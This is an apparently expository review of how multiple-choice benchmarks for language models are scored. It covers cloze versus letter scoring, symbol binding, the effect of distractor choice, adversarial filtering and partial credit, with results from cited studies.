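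These findings do not rule out competition in ordinary cloze scoring, where the prompt doesn't list the options. Nearly all the probability then lies outside the options, so the inequality excludes very little. Subtraction did raise accuracy in that setting, but this doesn't prove competition, because subtraction corrects for anything that makes an option probable or improbable regardless of the question. It also introduces a bias against answers that suit many questions. When the prompt listed the options, subtraction generally lowered the accuracy of the strongest models. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend subtraction for base models that see only the question, and letter scoring without correction for instruction-tuned models.

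### Tying a letter to its option

Letter scoring needs no correction for length or wording, because every answer is a single letter. It also takes one run of the model per item instead of one per option. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022) corrupted the options on three tests to measure how much less letter scoring depends on wording than cloze scoring does. When they switched letters in the options between upper and lower case at random, the accuracy of Codex, a version of GPT-3 with further training on code, fell by 12.4 points on average under cloze scoring and by 1.3 under letter scoring. Random extra spaces lowered accuracy by 10.3 points under cloze scoring and by 0.5 under letter scoring.

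Letter scoring also requires the model to match its answer to the right letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives the example of a question about the colour of corn, with "yellow" as option A. The model has to arrive at "yellow" and then convert it to "A". *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also describes answering by letter as a two-stage computation. Robinson and colleagues call the second step *symbol binding*, and found that GPT-3 was bad at it. In one item, GPT-3 gave "A" the highest probability when A stood for pizza, and still did so after the researchers reversed the list so that A stood for French beans.

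To measure binding, they put the options in every possible order, of which there are 24 for four options, and record which option the model chooses each time. The score is the share of orders in which the model makes its most frequent choice. If a model chooses solar in 18 of the 24 orders, it scores 75%. A model that always picks A scores 25%, because each option comes first in six of the 24 orders. The score reflects consistency rather than knowledge, so a model that always chooses coal would score 100%.

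On 100 OpenBookQA questions, GPT-2 and the smaller InstructGPT were close to 25%. Codex and the larger InstructGPT, both of which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, were far more consistent, and GPT-3 itself did about half as well as they did. Accuracy on the full set of 500 questions followed the same pattern:

| Model | Best cloze score | Letter score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 57.4% | 41.4% |
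| InstructGPT | 58.4% | 77.4% |
| Codex | 65.6% | 83.0% |

Further training on code and instructions raised the cloze score by one to eight points and the letter score by 36 to 42. The models seem unlikely to have learned enough science from this training to explain the larger gain. GPT-3's low letter score probably reflected trouble matching letters to options more than missing knowledge.

Robinson and colleagues then tested Codex on 20 datasets with solved examples in the prompt. Letter scoring was 9.7 points better on average, even though they gave cloze scoring an unfair advantage by using whichever rule scored best on each dataset. Cloze scoring did better on four datasets, including WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, and PIQA, which is about everyday physical tasks. Three of the four tend to have very short answers, so wording has less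 effect on their cloze scores.

Training a model on multiple-choice questions does not guarantee good binding. Xue, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Strengthened Symbol Binding Makes Large Language Models Reliable Multiple-Choice Selectors*, found that preferences for particular options, such as letter bias, persisted after such training, and attributed them to weak binding. To reduce these preferences, they train the model on the content of the options as well as the letters. The prompt's layout can also interfere. Most models use different tokens for a letter at the start of a line and the same letter after a space, so Gu and colleagues put a space before each letter in the list to match the token the model has to predict.

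### Tasks that favour one method

Codex's results raise the question of why some tests favour cloze scoring even when a model is good at binding. Lee and colleagues compared the two methods on 22 models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families, with between 0.6 and 24 billion parameters. Without solved examples, the average accuracies on eight benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Cloze | Letter | Higher score |
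|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 41.5% | 77.8% | Letter, by 36.3 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 39.7% | 69.4% | Letter, by 29.7 points |
| OpenBookQA | 43.9% | 73.5% | Letter, by 29.6 points |
| ARC-Easy | 62.6% | 89.1% | Letter, by 26.5 points |
| MMLU | 40.1% | 63.6% | Letter, by 23.5 points |
| WinoGrande | 65.6% | 58.1% | Cloze, by 7.5 points |
| PIQA | 78.0% | 60.3% | Cloze, by 17.8 points |
| HellaSwag | 70.8% | 34.4% | Cloze, by 36.4 points |

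The first five consist mostly of questions, and the last three ask the model to continue or complete a text. A HellaSwag item might describe a man putting bread in a toaster and offer four versions of what he does next. Lee and colleagues suggest that cloze scoring suits such items because models learn from continuous text, whereas a question that begins "Which of the following" makes sense only if the model can see the options.

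The averages conceal large differences between models. On HellaSwag, all six Llama and Mistral base models scored about 25% by letter, which is chance accuracy, while the instruction-tuned Mistral-Small-24B scored 86.3%, more than its 80.7% by cloze scoring. Solved examples also change the picture, as two of the base models show:

| Model and benchmark | Method | No examples | One example | Ten examples |
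|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HellaSwag | Letter | 29.2% | 84.5% | 85.5% |
| | Cloze | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Challenge | Letter | 92.5% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| | Cloze | 41.0% | 55.5% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, HellaSwag | Letter | 25.1% | 25.5% | 25.7% |
| | Cloze | 62.7% | 62.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ARC-Easy | Letter | 67.4% | 49.9% | 37.9% |
| | Cloze | 55.0% | 61.1% | 70.0% |

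A single example raised Qwen3-8B's letter score on HellaSwag from near chance to well above its cloze score. Evidently the model could already pick the right ending, but needed an example to answer by letter. Examples did not improve the much smaller Llama model's letter score on HellaSwag, and on ARC-Easy they reversed which method scored higher. Lee and colleagues stress that even ten examples often fail to make up for the wrong format. That holds for Qwen3-8B on ARC-Challenge, but which method suits a benchmark clearly also depends on the model and the prompt.

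The prompts and scoring method may also have lowered the cloze scores on the question benchmarks. The cloze prompts that Lee and colleagues print for these items end after the question, without the cue "Answer:" that Gu and colleagues add. Adding one solved example, which shows the model that an answer comes next, raised Qwen3-8B's cloze score on CommonsenseQA from 31.1% to 70.8%. Lee and colleagues also divided by the number of tokens throughout, although subtraction did much better on OpenBookQA in earlier work on GPT-3. These choices may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it, since the same model scored 84.8% on CommonsenseQA when it answered by letter, also with one example.

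Lee and colleagues next tried to choose the better method for each item. They trained a small language model, DeBERTaV3, to assign each item to letter or cloze scoring. One version learned from 200 items per benchmark that the researchers had labeled using grammatical rules. They labeled an item "cloze" only if an option could complete its text as a natural sentence. This version did worse than using the better method for the whole benchmark, by 17.0 points on OpenBookQA and 7.9 on MMLU.

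The other version of the classifier learned from the tested model's own results. If the model got a training item right by only one method, that method became the label, provided it also gave the correct answer a higher probability than the other method did. If both methods were right, the label was the method with the clearly larger lead over the runner-up. Items the model got wrong by both methods were excluded. This classifier scored higher than the better single method by 7.4 points on PIQA, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 5.7 on HellaSwag. The average change was below one point on the two ARC sets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, and the MMLU score fell by 1.2. Lee and colleagues conclude that fixed formats underestimate models, and that models' preferences follow patterns that people cannot easily see.

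A simpler explanation for the gains is that the classifier used the position of the correct option (the key). According to its description, its input includes "the index of the answer", which may mean that position. Llama-3.2-1B scored 49.1% by letter on PIQA, which has two options, as it would if it nearly always picked the same letter. A classifier given the key could use letter scoring whenever that letter is right, and cloze scoring, with its 76.7% accuracy, for the other items. The expected result is 0.49 + 0.51 × 0.767, or 88%, and the reported one is 88.4%. The same calculation for HellaSwag gives 72%, against a reported 71.8%. Without the key, it is hard to see how a classifier could identify which of a model's chance-level answers were right. Until someone repeats the experiment without that input, the gains are weak evidence of hidden ability. The comparison of letter and cloze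 scoring does not depend on the classifier.

### Small models and early training

Developers still use cloze scoring for small or unfinished models because these models often cannot answer by letter. Gu and colleagues tracked OLMo-7B-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, during training. Its letter score on MMLU stayed at chance until the model had processed about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already rising. Later the cloze score levelled off and the letter score overtook it. A developer who looked only at the letter score would have seen no progress for a long time and then a sudden improvement, although the model had been learning the subjects throughout.

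The pattern was similar across finished models. On ARC-Challenge, the eight weakest of the 15 base models scored near chance by letter, but their cloze scores were above chance and differed enough to rank them. For strong models, cloze scoring is less informative. Llama3-70B scored 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by cloze, so its error rate was almost five times as high by cloze. Some items don't work under cloze scoring however good the model is. For example, the probability of "none of the above" as a continuation is little evidence of whether the other options are wrong, because the prompt doesn't include them.

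The OLMES standard therefore runs both methods, with five solved examples, and reports the higher score, so two models' reported scores can come from different methods. On ARC-Challenge, Llama2-7B's 54.2% is a cloze score and Llama2-13B's 67.3% is a letter score. Some of the 13-point difference may reflect the larger model's skill at choosing an option's letter rather than better knowledge of science.

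### The most probable letter and the written answer

An instruction-tuned model's most probable letter can differ from the answer it writes. Letter scoring uses only the probabilities of the option letters as the first token of the reply. The reply may instead start with "Sure" or a refusal, and the letter probabilities at that point need not match the answer that follows. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, measured this mismatch on six Llama 2 and Mistral models. Even when the prompt asked for only a single letter, Llama2-7b-Chat's most probable letter differed from its written answer on 51.4% of MMLU questions. Its accuracy was 41.0% by written answer and 34.9% by letter.

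The mismatch and the difference in accuracy were both smaller for larger models. The mismatch was 13.2% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 9.0% for Mixtral. But the two methods can give similar accuracies and still disagree on many questions. Mistral-7b v0.1 scored 52.0% on its written answers and 51.2% by letter, with disagreement on 15.1% of the questions. Some of those disagreements cancelled out, and in others both answers were wrong.

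Refusals account for part of the mismatch, which reached 66.2% for Llama2-7b-Chat on 414 survey questions about public issues, where refusals were common. The same model refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, so it failed that section when scored on its written answers, whereas letter scoring always recorded a choice. Written answers are better evidence of how the chatbot behaves, but letter scores may be better evidence of what it has learned.

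An example of the answer format can bias a model toward the letter in the example. Wang and colleagues added a dummy question to the survey prompt, with placeholders for options and the line "Answer: C". The most probable letter for Llama2-70b-Chat was then C about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only included an instruction to start with a letter. Its written answers were more evenly spread across the options. For five of the six models, written answers also changed less than letter choices when the researchers shuffled the options. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports the same advantage after a wider range of changes to the prompt. The exception was a Mistral model whose letters and written answers agreed and were about equally stable.

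Scoring written answers also causes errors, because programs can misread the replies. If a model replied "A and B are fossil fuels, so I would go for C", a program that takes the first letter it finds would record A. Wang and colleagues labelled 2,070 survey replies by hand to test how accurately different programs read them.

| Method of reading the reply | Replies classified correctly |
|---|---|
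| Matching strings of text | 55% |
| Mistral-7b, instruction only | 35% |
| Mistral-7b, four examples in the prompt | 72% |
| Mistral-7b, further training on 80 labelled replies | 96% |
| Mistral-7b, further training on 1,000 labelled replies | 99% |

Survey replies with many refusals are probably harder to interpret than exam answers, and the best program was trained on replies from the same models it was tested on. Even so, an extraction method that misreads almost half the replies could easily produce a difference between two models larger than the six points between Llama2-7b-Chat's two scores. Eighty hand-labelled replies were enough to remove most of the error.

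### Asking about a sentence and measuring its probability

Written answers are closer to how people use a chatbot, but the probabilities a model gives to words are sometimes better evidence of what it has learned. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, make this case for knowledge of language. To test whether a model has learned that verbs agree with their subjects, a tester can compare the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote those words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. The second method requires the model both to have the right probabilities and to report them in answer to a question.

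Hu and Levy compared the two methods on three Flan-T5 models and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, using four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence
- choosing the more plausible of two last words, as in "The archer released the arrow" or "interview"
- judging whether a single sentence is good English
- choosing the better of two sentences, such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied"

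For each task, Hu and Levy tried three ways of asking. Direct measurement nearly always did best, though the exceptions included the largest Flan-T5 and the two GPT-3.5 models on the plausibility task. The results of asking and of direct measurement also correlated less as the task and the wording of the question moved further from plain next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a model's failure to answer a question about grammar does not prove that it lacks the grammatical knowledge. Solved examples might have narrowed the gap, but they gave the models none. They also could not include chat models such as ChatGPT because OpenAI did not provide their token probabilities.

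In the last task, the model saw two numbered sentences and had to answer "1" or "2", which is letter scoring with numbers. Hu and Levy found that comparing the sentences' probabilities worked better, whereas Robinson and colleagues found that letters usually beat cloze scoring. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. Ungrammatical sentences are rare in training text, so probability directly measures whether a sentence is good English. It measures whether an answer to a science question is true much less directly, since it also depends on how common the wording is. For the same reason, cloze scoring agrees poorly with graded free answers, even though it seems closer than letter scoring to producing an answer.

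## How the wrong options set the score

Cloze scoring and letter scoring both compare the correct answer with the wrong options, so a model's accuracy depends partly on how those options were written or selected. The same model can score well with one set of wrong options and poorly with another.

### The key and its strongest rival

Let s(a) be the score that cloze scoring gives an option a, by whichever rule the tester uses. An item with k options counts as correct when

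s(key) > max(s(d₁), s(d₂), …, s(dₖ₋₁))

where d₁ to dₖ₋₁ are the distractors. Only the highest-scoring distractor matters. Accuracy is the share of items on which the key beats it, so it describes a model and a set of options together.

Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.30 after "The capital of Australia is", and a tester can offer it either of two sets of distractors:

| Distractors and their probabilities | Canberra's share of the listed probability | Result |
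|---|---|---|
| Wellington 0.02, Perth 0.01, Darwin 0.01 | 88% | Correct |
| Wellington 0.02, Perth 0.01, Sydney 0.35 | 44% | Wrong |

Replacing Darwin with Sydney turns an easy success into an error, although the model's probability for Canberra is 0.30 in both cases. Canberra's 44% share would have been enough if the other three options had shares of 20%, 20% and 16%. With four options, the correct answer is always chosen if its share is above 50% and never chosen if its share is below 25%. In between, the result depends on how the distractors divide the rest.

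In cloze scoring, the model scores each option separately, so adding a wrong option doesn't change the other scores. The addition can turn a right answer into a wrong one but never the reverse, so accuracy either falls or stays the same. When the model sees all the options together, accuracy can also rise, because a new option can change how the model responds to the others.

### Predicting accuracy from scale

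Developers want to know how good a larger model will be before they pay to train it. The log-likelihood a model gives to ordinary text improves quite predictably with compute, the amount of calculation used in training, but accuracy on a particular benchmark is much harder to predict. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) trace much of this difficulty to the wrong options.

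One study tested five families of models, none above 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each item, it measured how closely the score correlated with compute within a family at each stage of the calculation that leads to accuracy. On ARC-Challenge, the log-likelihood of the correct answer had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the items. When the correct answer's probability was divided by the total for all the listed options, only 40% of the items had a correlation that high. Converting the results into right and wrong answers weakened the correlation further.

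Some of that last loss is unavoidable, because an item that every model in a family answers correctly has a constant score, which cannot correlate with anything. But the larger loss came earlier, when the score was still continuous and the only change was adding the distractors to the calculation. Schaeffer and colleagues also tried the *Brier score*, which adds up the squared differences between each option's share and its ideal value, 1 for the key and 0 for the rest. It hardly helped, because it also depends on the distractors.

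The probabilities of the key and of the distractors tended to rise together as compute increased, presumably because larger models are better at predicting what kind of answer comes next. But among items where the key had the same probability, the probability on the distractors varied by several orders of magnitude. These variations do not cancel out over many items. Moving probability from one distractor to another does not affect accuracy while both are far below the key, but it changes the result as soon as one of them overtakes the key. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every distractor on every item, but leave open whether anyone can do this accurately.

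### Choosing the least incorrect option

Since the key only has to beat its rivals, a correct choice doesn't show that the model would reject those rivals if it saw them alone. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, tested this on seven models. From MMLU and the medical benchmark MedMCQA, they took knowledge questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. They then asked the model about each option separately, as a true-or-false question. In another version, they replaced the key with "None of the above", which made that the correct choice. These are some of the results on MMLU, without solved examples:

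| Model | Accepted the key as true | Rejected distractors as false | Chose "None of the above" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% | 22.6% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 90.7% | 58.8% | 24.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% | 60.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models may pick the option they rate least incorrect without rating it the only correct one. The true-or-false results only weakly support this, because a tendency to answer yes would produce the same pattern. Llama 3 70B answered yes to 97% of the correct options and 58% of the wrong ones. The "None of the above" results avoid that problem, but some failures came from unfamiliarity with the format. Solved examples raised GPT-3.5's score from 23.7% to 48.5% and GPT-4o's from 60.3% to 68.6%. Even with the examples, GPT-4o chose a wrong option on almost a third of the questions it had answered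 correctly in every option order.

They also took items the models had got wrong and replaced the chosen distractor with meaningless characters. The models then chose the key in 31% to 58% of cases. Blind guessing among the three remaining options would be right a third of the time, so only the higher figures suggest that a single attractive distractor had hidden some knowledge.

How much credit a model deserves for choosing the least incorrect option depends on what the test is for. Many exams ask for the best answer, and people who are unsure also pick the least bad one. But the amount of credit given can change how models rank. On the original MMLU items, Llama 3 70B scored 78.9% and GPT-3.5 scored 65.0%. When Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy over the original and altered versions, Llama 3 70B scored 60.2% and GPT-3.5 scored 63.2%.

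### Writing and ranking distractors

Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017) write in *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions* that a distractor should be false but plausible, fit the question grammatically, belong to the same category as the correct answer and suit the topic. For example, a question about animals and energy should not offer "newspaper" or "bingo". When they wrote science questions themselves, finding reasonable distractors took more time than anything else.

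A classifier suggested distractors, or wrong options, for SciQ, a set of 13,679 science questions. It learned from 3,705 real exam questions to distinguish their distractors from random expressions. Its inputs included the words' meanings, their lengths and whether the candidate and the correct answer belonged to the same category, as heart and liver are both organs. For each new question, it ranked candidates from a list of about 489,000 expressions. For a question with the answer "nitrogen", the top six were oxygen, hydrogen, nutrient, calcium, silicon and soil, of which nutrient and soil are not elements. A crowd worker could accept up to two of the six suggestions and had to write at least one distractor. The classifier supplied 36.1% of SciQ's distractors.

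He et al. used similarity more directly for their test of similes. Each distractor had to be related in meaning to the key but make the sentence illogical. For "running around as ___ as a bee", the key is "busy" and the distractors are "yellow", "idle" and "messy". They collected candidates from the key's antonyms and from typical properties of the things in the sentence. They then used RoBERTa-large to compare the sentence containing the key with the sentence containing each candidate, and kept the three closest candidates as distractors. The two requirements conflict because a word very close to the key is more likely to be right as well, so people had to check the distractors.

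Language models can now write distractors. *SciCustom* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collects existing questions and answers on a chosen scientific topic and has a language model add the wrong options. On six chemistry topics, the correlation between its rankings of ten models and those from expert-made tests ranged from 0.42 to 0.89. On technical chemistry it was 0.86, compared with 0.03 for GPQA, a general science benchmark. These results support the procedure as a whole but provide little evidence about the distractors, because the method also chose questions to match the topic.

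Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, compared distractors from language models with those from exam writers. They measured how common each option's concept was in large collections of text, and found that the two kinds of distractors often followed the same pattern. With both, the correct answer tends to be a more common concept than the distractors, a flaw that gives test-takers a clue.

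### Adversarial filtering

Another method is to generate far more wrong options than a test needs and keep the ones that fool a classifier. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced this as *adversarial filtering*. Their benchmark has 113,000 items, each with the start of a video caption and four possible endings. One item begins with a woman taking a seat at a piano, and the key is that she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". They made the distractors as follows:

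1. A language model wrote 1,023 different endings for each caption. Nine of these became its provisional distractors.
2. A program split the items at random, 80% for training and 20% for testing, and trained a classifier on the larger part to distinguish real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the smaller part, the program looked for distractors that the classifier rated below the real ending. For each item it replaced two of these easy distractors with unused endings that the classifier rated higher.
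4. The program repeated the last two steps with new random splits until the classifier stopped getting worse. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance.
5. Crowd workers saw the real ending among five of the remaining distractors. They marked endings that were gibberish, and the item stayed in the set if they ranked the real ending first or second.

The classifier used only features of style, such as length, common words and how predictable the wording was. Filtering was meant to remove these giveaways so that a model would have to work out what could happen next. People scored 88% on the finished test, while the best models scored below 60%.

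BERT soon scored over 86% on SWAG, largely by learning the style of the machine-written endings. To find out why the filter had failed to prevent this, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) repeated the filtering in *HellaSwag* with BERT-large as the classifier. On endings from SWAG's original language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below roughly 75%, however long the filtering ran, because that model wrote too few convincing ones. On endings from GPT, a stronger model, it fell below 30%. Good filtering therefore needs both a strong classifier and a strong text generator.

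HellaSwag uses wrong endings generated by GPT and filtered with BERT-large, and adds passages from how-to articles to the video captions. People scored 95.6% on it and BERT-large scored 47.3%. An older model that had reached 59% on SWAG scored 33.3% on HellaSwag.

A filter that selects convincing wrong endings will also select some that aren't wrong. Before human checking, people scored only about 60% on HellaSwag's caption items. Zellers and colleagues had workers rate how realistic the endings were, replaced the machine-written endings that seemed realistic and kept the contexts on which workers agreed most, which raised human accuracy to 94%. Without this checking, the items would have been hard for models partly because they had more than one reasonable answer.

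### Testing a model that helped make the options

Choosing distractors because they fool one model puts that model at a disadvantage. Two equally good models might each be fooled by a third of all possible distractors, but by different ones. If a tester kept only distractors that fool the first model, that model would fail every item while the second would do about as well as before, and the gap between their scores would come entirely from the choice of filter.

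In practice, models share many weaknesses, so the effect is smaller. BERT-large filtered HellaSwag's endings and still scored higher than every other model in the study. Zellers and colleagues infer that making the items hard for BERT also made them hard for the rest. RoBERTa-large likewise came first among the four models that He and colleagues tested, although it had selected the distractors. Neither result rules out a bias, because both models might have led by more if another model had selected the distractors.

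If a tested model wrote the distractors, its score could be biased up or down. Under cloze scoring, a model tends to give its own sentences a high probability, so it is more likely to score a distractor above the correct answer. When the model is shown the whole list of options, it might instead be better at rejecting distractors that it generated as false statements. Repeating the test with distractors from an unrelated model would show which effect is larger.

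### Finding distractors that nobody chooses

Exam developers have long used *distractor analysis* to check their options after a test. They count how many people chose each option, separately for those with high and low total scores. For the question about renewable energy, the counts for 100 strong and 100 weak students might look like this:

| Option | Strong students | Weak students |
|---|---|---|
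| Solar (key) | 90 | 45 |
| Natural gas | 8 | 35 |
| Coal | 2 | 20 |
| Oil | 0 | 0 |

Natural gas and coal work as intended as wrong options, because the students who choose them mostly know less. If more strong students than weak ones had chosen natural gas, the developers would check whether it was also a defensible answer or whether the answer key was wrong.

If nobody considers oil, removing it from the item changes no answers. A student who guesses among the other three options is right a third of the time instead of a quarter, so the usual correction for chance removes too little. On a test made up of such items, an accuracy of 60% becomes a corrected score of 47% if the formula uses all four options, but 40% if it uses only the three that students consider.

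The same analysis works for language models if a tester counts choices over many models or over repeated replies from one. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, define a distractor's strength as its share of a model's wrong answers. They studied questions used to train reasoning models with rewards for correct choices, but their account of undeserved successes applies to tests too. If a model's reasoning is wrong, they write the probability that it still chooses the key as

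(1 − λ)s + λ/n

Here n is the number of options, λ is the weight of random guessing and s is the model's preference for the key despite its faulty reasoning, for instance because the distractors are easy to rule out. If λ is 0.2 and s is 0.5, the probability with four options is 0.40 + 0.05, or 45%. Adding six options without changing s lowers it only to 42%. Keeping four options but making the distractors strong enough to lower s to 0.2 reduces it to 21%.

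Guo and colleagues cut MMLU-Pro questions down to the correct answer and one distractor, trained models on them and tested the models on questions with ten options. Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.2% after training with the strongest distractors, 52.4% with random ones and 49.4% with the weakest. Qwen2-7B scored 47.0%, 46.7% and 39.9% in the same order. Avoiding the weakest distractors evidently mattered more than finding the strongest. These results measure the effect of distractors in training, so they are only indirect evidence about their effect in tests.

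### Adding more options

MMLU-Pro, the best-known attempt to make a test harder with more options, raised the usual number from four to ten. *MMLU-Pro* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, reports that the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo grew from 1% on MMLU to 9% on the new test. But MMLU-Pro's developers also removed simple factual questions and added problems that need several steps of reasoning, so the comparison doesn't show how much the extra wrong options contributed. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) extends the approach with MMLU-Robust, which was made by repeatedly adding plausible wrong options to MMLU-Pro's ten options.

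Lee and Son (2026) isolated the number of options more carefully in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*. Models had to find the one sentence with a Korean spelling or spacing error in a list of otherwise correct sentences. They put each of 30 incorrect sentences in lists of 4, 10, 20, 50 and 100 sentences. For each incorrect sentence at each list length, they ran 1,000 trials with newly sampled distractors in a new order. The distractors came from either an easy pool of only simpler sentences or a full pool covering all levels of difficulty.

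The table gives accuracy with the full pool. For comparison, the last column is calculated by assuming that a model has the same chance q of rejecting each distractor and that its mistakes are independent. Accuracy is then q³ with four options and q⁹⁹ with a hundred.

| Model | 4 options | 100 options | Calculated for 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 98.8% | 85.7% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% | 41% |
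| HyperCLOVA X Think | 92.6% | 21.2% | 8% |
| A.X-4.0 | 89.0% | 56.6% | 2% |
| EXAONE 4.0 | 81.2% | 14.0% | 0.1% |

Scores can fall steeply as the list of options grows even if a model uses no shortcuts on the short list. A model that rejects 97.5% of distractors will pass most items with three distractors and fail most items with 99. The steep falls therefore may not show, as Lee and Son argue, that short lists overstate competence by letting models succeed through elimination and other shortcuts. All five models did better than this calculation predicts, probably because their mistakes were concentrated on particular sentences. The change in the models' order is more informative than the falls. HyperCLOVA X Think was ahead of A.X-4.0 with four options and far behind with a hundred, so the short test was a poor guide to how the two would compare on a long list.

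The strength of the distractors mattered as much as their number. EXAONE 4.0 scored 71.4% with a hundred options from the easy pool, but 14.0% with a hundred from the full pool. Lee and Son also added irrelevant text to check whether long prompts were lowering accuracy. With a hundred options, the accuracy of the Gemini models and A.X-4.0 varied by less than 14 percentage points across the kinds of added text. HyperCLOVA X Think's accuracy varied by 47 points on the easy pool, and both it and EXAONE 4.0 tended to choose sentences near the top of the list. The 1,000 trials make the averages precise for these 30 sentences, but 30 sentences on a single task are a narrow basis for conclusions about multiple choice in general.

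The Korean distractors were very unlikely to be right answers by accident, because Lee and Son kept only sentences that three spell checkers accepted. Most subjects have no such check. For *Turkish MMLU Pro*, Bayram (2026) took 12,000 Turkish exam questions with five options each and added five more options to each question, copied from other questions in the same subject. A program collected up to 100 candidates from similar questions, and the language model Gemma 4 26B had to pick five, even if none was suitable.

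On 981 questions that Bayram could compare in both forms, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 93.7% with five options to 83.1% with ten. Fewer lucky guesses explain very little of this drop, because under the simple model behind chance correction, doubling the options should have lowered accuracy by less than one point. With ten options, GPT-6 Astra missed 115 questions that it had answered correctly with five, and correctly answered 11 that it had missed. In 102 of the 115, it chose one of the borrowed options.

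In distractor analysis, so many errors from a strong test-taker would be a reason to check the options, and accuracy fell most where a borrowed option could easily be right. If a question asks which of several animals is not a mammal, for example, a bird borrowed from another question is a second correct answer. Accuracy fell by 24.4 points on the 250 questions that a keyword search flagged as negative in this way, and by 5.9 points on the others. Two reviewers also examined a sample of 200 questions from the full set. One found more than one right answer in 47, and the other in 31, with 25 left unresolved. Their judgments were not independent, because they reconciled their records afterwards, and Bayram could not establish whether they had used AI tools.

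The comparison is also weak because the new version changed the order and letters of the original options, and only one model took both versions. Gemma 4 26B had selected the borrowed options, and it scored 57.5% on the ten-option version. Bayram could not tell whether its role as selector had raised or lowered that score, because there was no second set of options from another selector. Bayram concludes that the lower scores are not evidence of a better test, and recommends adding fewer options or dropping the question when test writers cannot find five that are definitely wrong.

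## Partially correct distractors and partial credit

The answer key for the Turkish test listed some of the borrowed options as wrong when they were acceptable answers. Many other distractors are partly correct, but ordinary accuracy gives them no more credit than completely wrong answers.

### Four kinds of partly correct option

Strictly, a *partially correct distractor* meets some but not all of the conditions the key meets. Three other kinds of option resemble it but need different treatment. The examples below answer the question "Why do most Brazilians speak Portuguese?", whose key is "Portugal colonised Brazil from the 1500s".

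| Kind of option | Example | Fair mark |
|---|---|---|
| Meets only some conditions | "Portugal colonised Brazil from the 1900s" | Wrong, though choosing it may reflect partial knowledge |
| True, but does not answer the question | "Brazil is the largest country in South America" | Wrong |
| Correct, but less good | "Brazil has a colonial past" | Wrong only if the question asks for the best answer |
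| Also correct | "Brazil belonged to the Portuguese Empire" | Right, so the item needs repair |

The last three kinds occur in *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that asks models to answer as a writer of a particular time and place would. One item asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna, as a radio handbook of 1924 might explain it. "Compact size" is a real advantage, but these antennas did not exist until the 1940s, so the key is "insufficient information". Another item asks what a theosophical magazine of 1903 would say about the soul after death. One distractor gets the doctrine right but explains it too self-consciously for a magazine written by believers. In an engineering problem from 1895, the key is "13.36 lbs" and one distractor is "13.4 lbf", the same force after rounding. The benchmark also uses distractors that are wrong only in style,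 which may be why "13.4 lbf" counts as an error.

### A question with two conditions

Consider the question "Which South American country has Portuguese as an official language?" The correct answer, Brazil, matches both the continent and the language. Suppose a model can identify every country's continent but not its official languages, and picks at random among the options it can't rule out. The table compares its expected accuracy with that of a model that can identify only the languages.

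| Distractors | Knows only continents | Knows only languages |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, Norway, Japan | 100% | 100% |
| Argentina, Kenya, Norway | 50% | 100% |
| Argentina, Peru, Chile | 25% | 100% |
| Argentina, Angola, Kenya | 50% | 50% |

If m distractors meet every condition the model knows about, its expected accuracy is 1/(1 + m).

With Kenya, Norway and Japan as distractors, a perfect score means that the model knows the continents or the languages, but not necessarily both. If Argentina is added, a model that knows only the continents loses half its marks. With Argentina, Peru and Chile, the question tests only languages, so a model that knows only the continents scores no better than one that knows nothing. Only the last set of distractors requires both pieces of knowledge for a perfect score.

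The last set also makes errors more informative. Choosing Argentina suggests that the model doesn't know the languages, and choosing Angola suggests that it doesn't know the continents. These inferences hold only if the model compared the options with both conditions. It might have chosen Argentina because the name often appears near "South American", or because Argentina was option A. In practice, diagnoses based on the chosen distractor are often wrong. Kenya, which meets neither condition, provides a rough check. If a model chooses options like Argentina on 30 of 100 items and options like Kenya on 10, blind guessing could explain about 10 of the 30. A more direct check is to ask the model separately which language Argentina uses.

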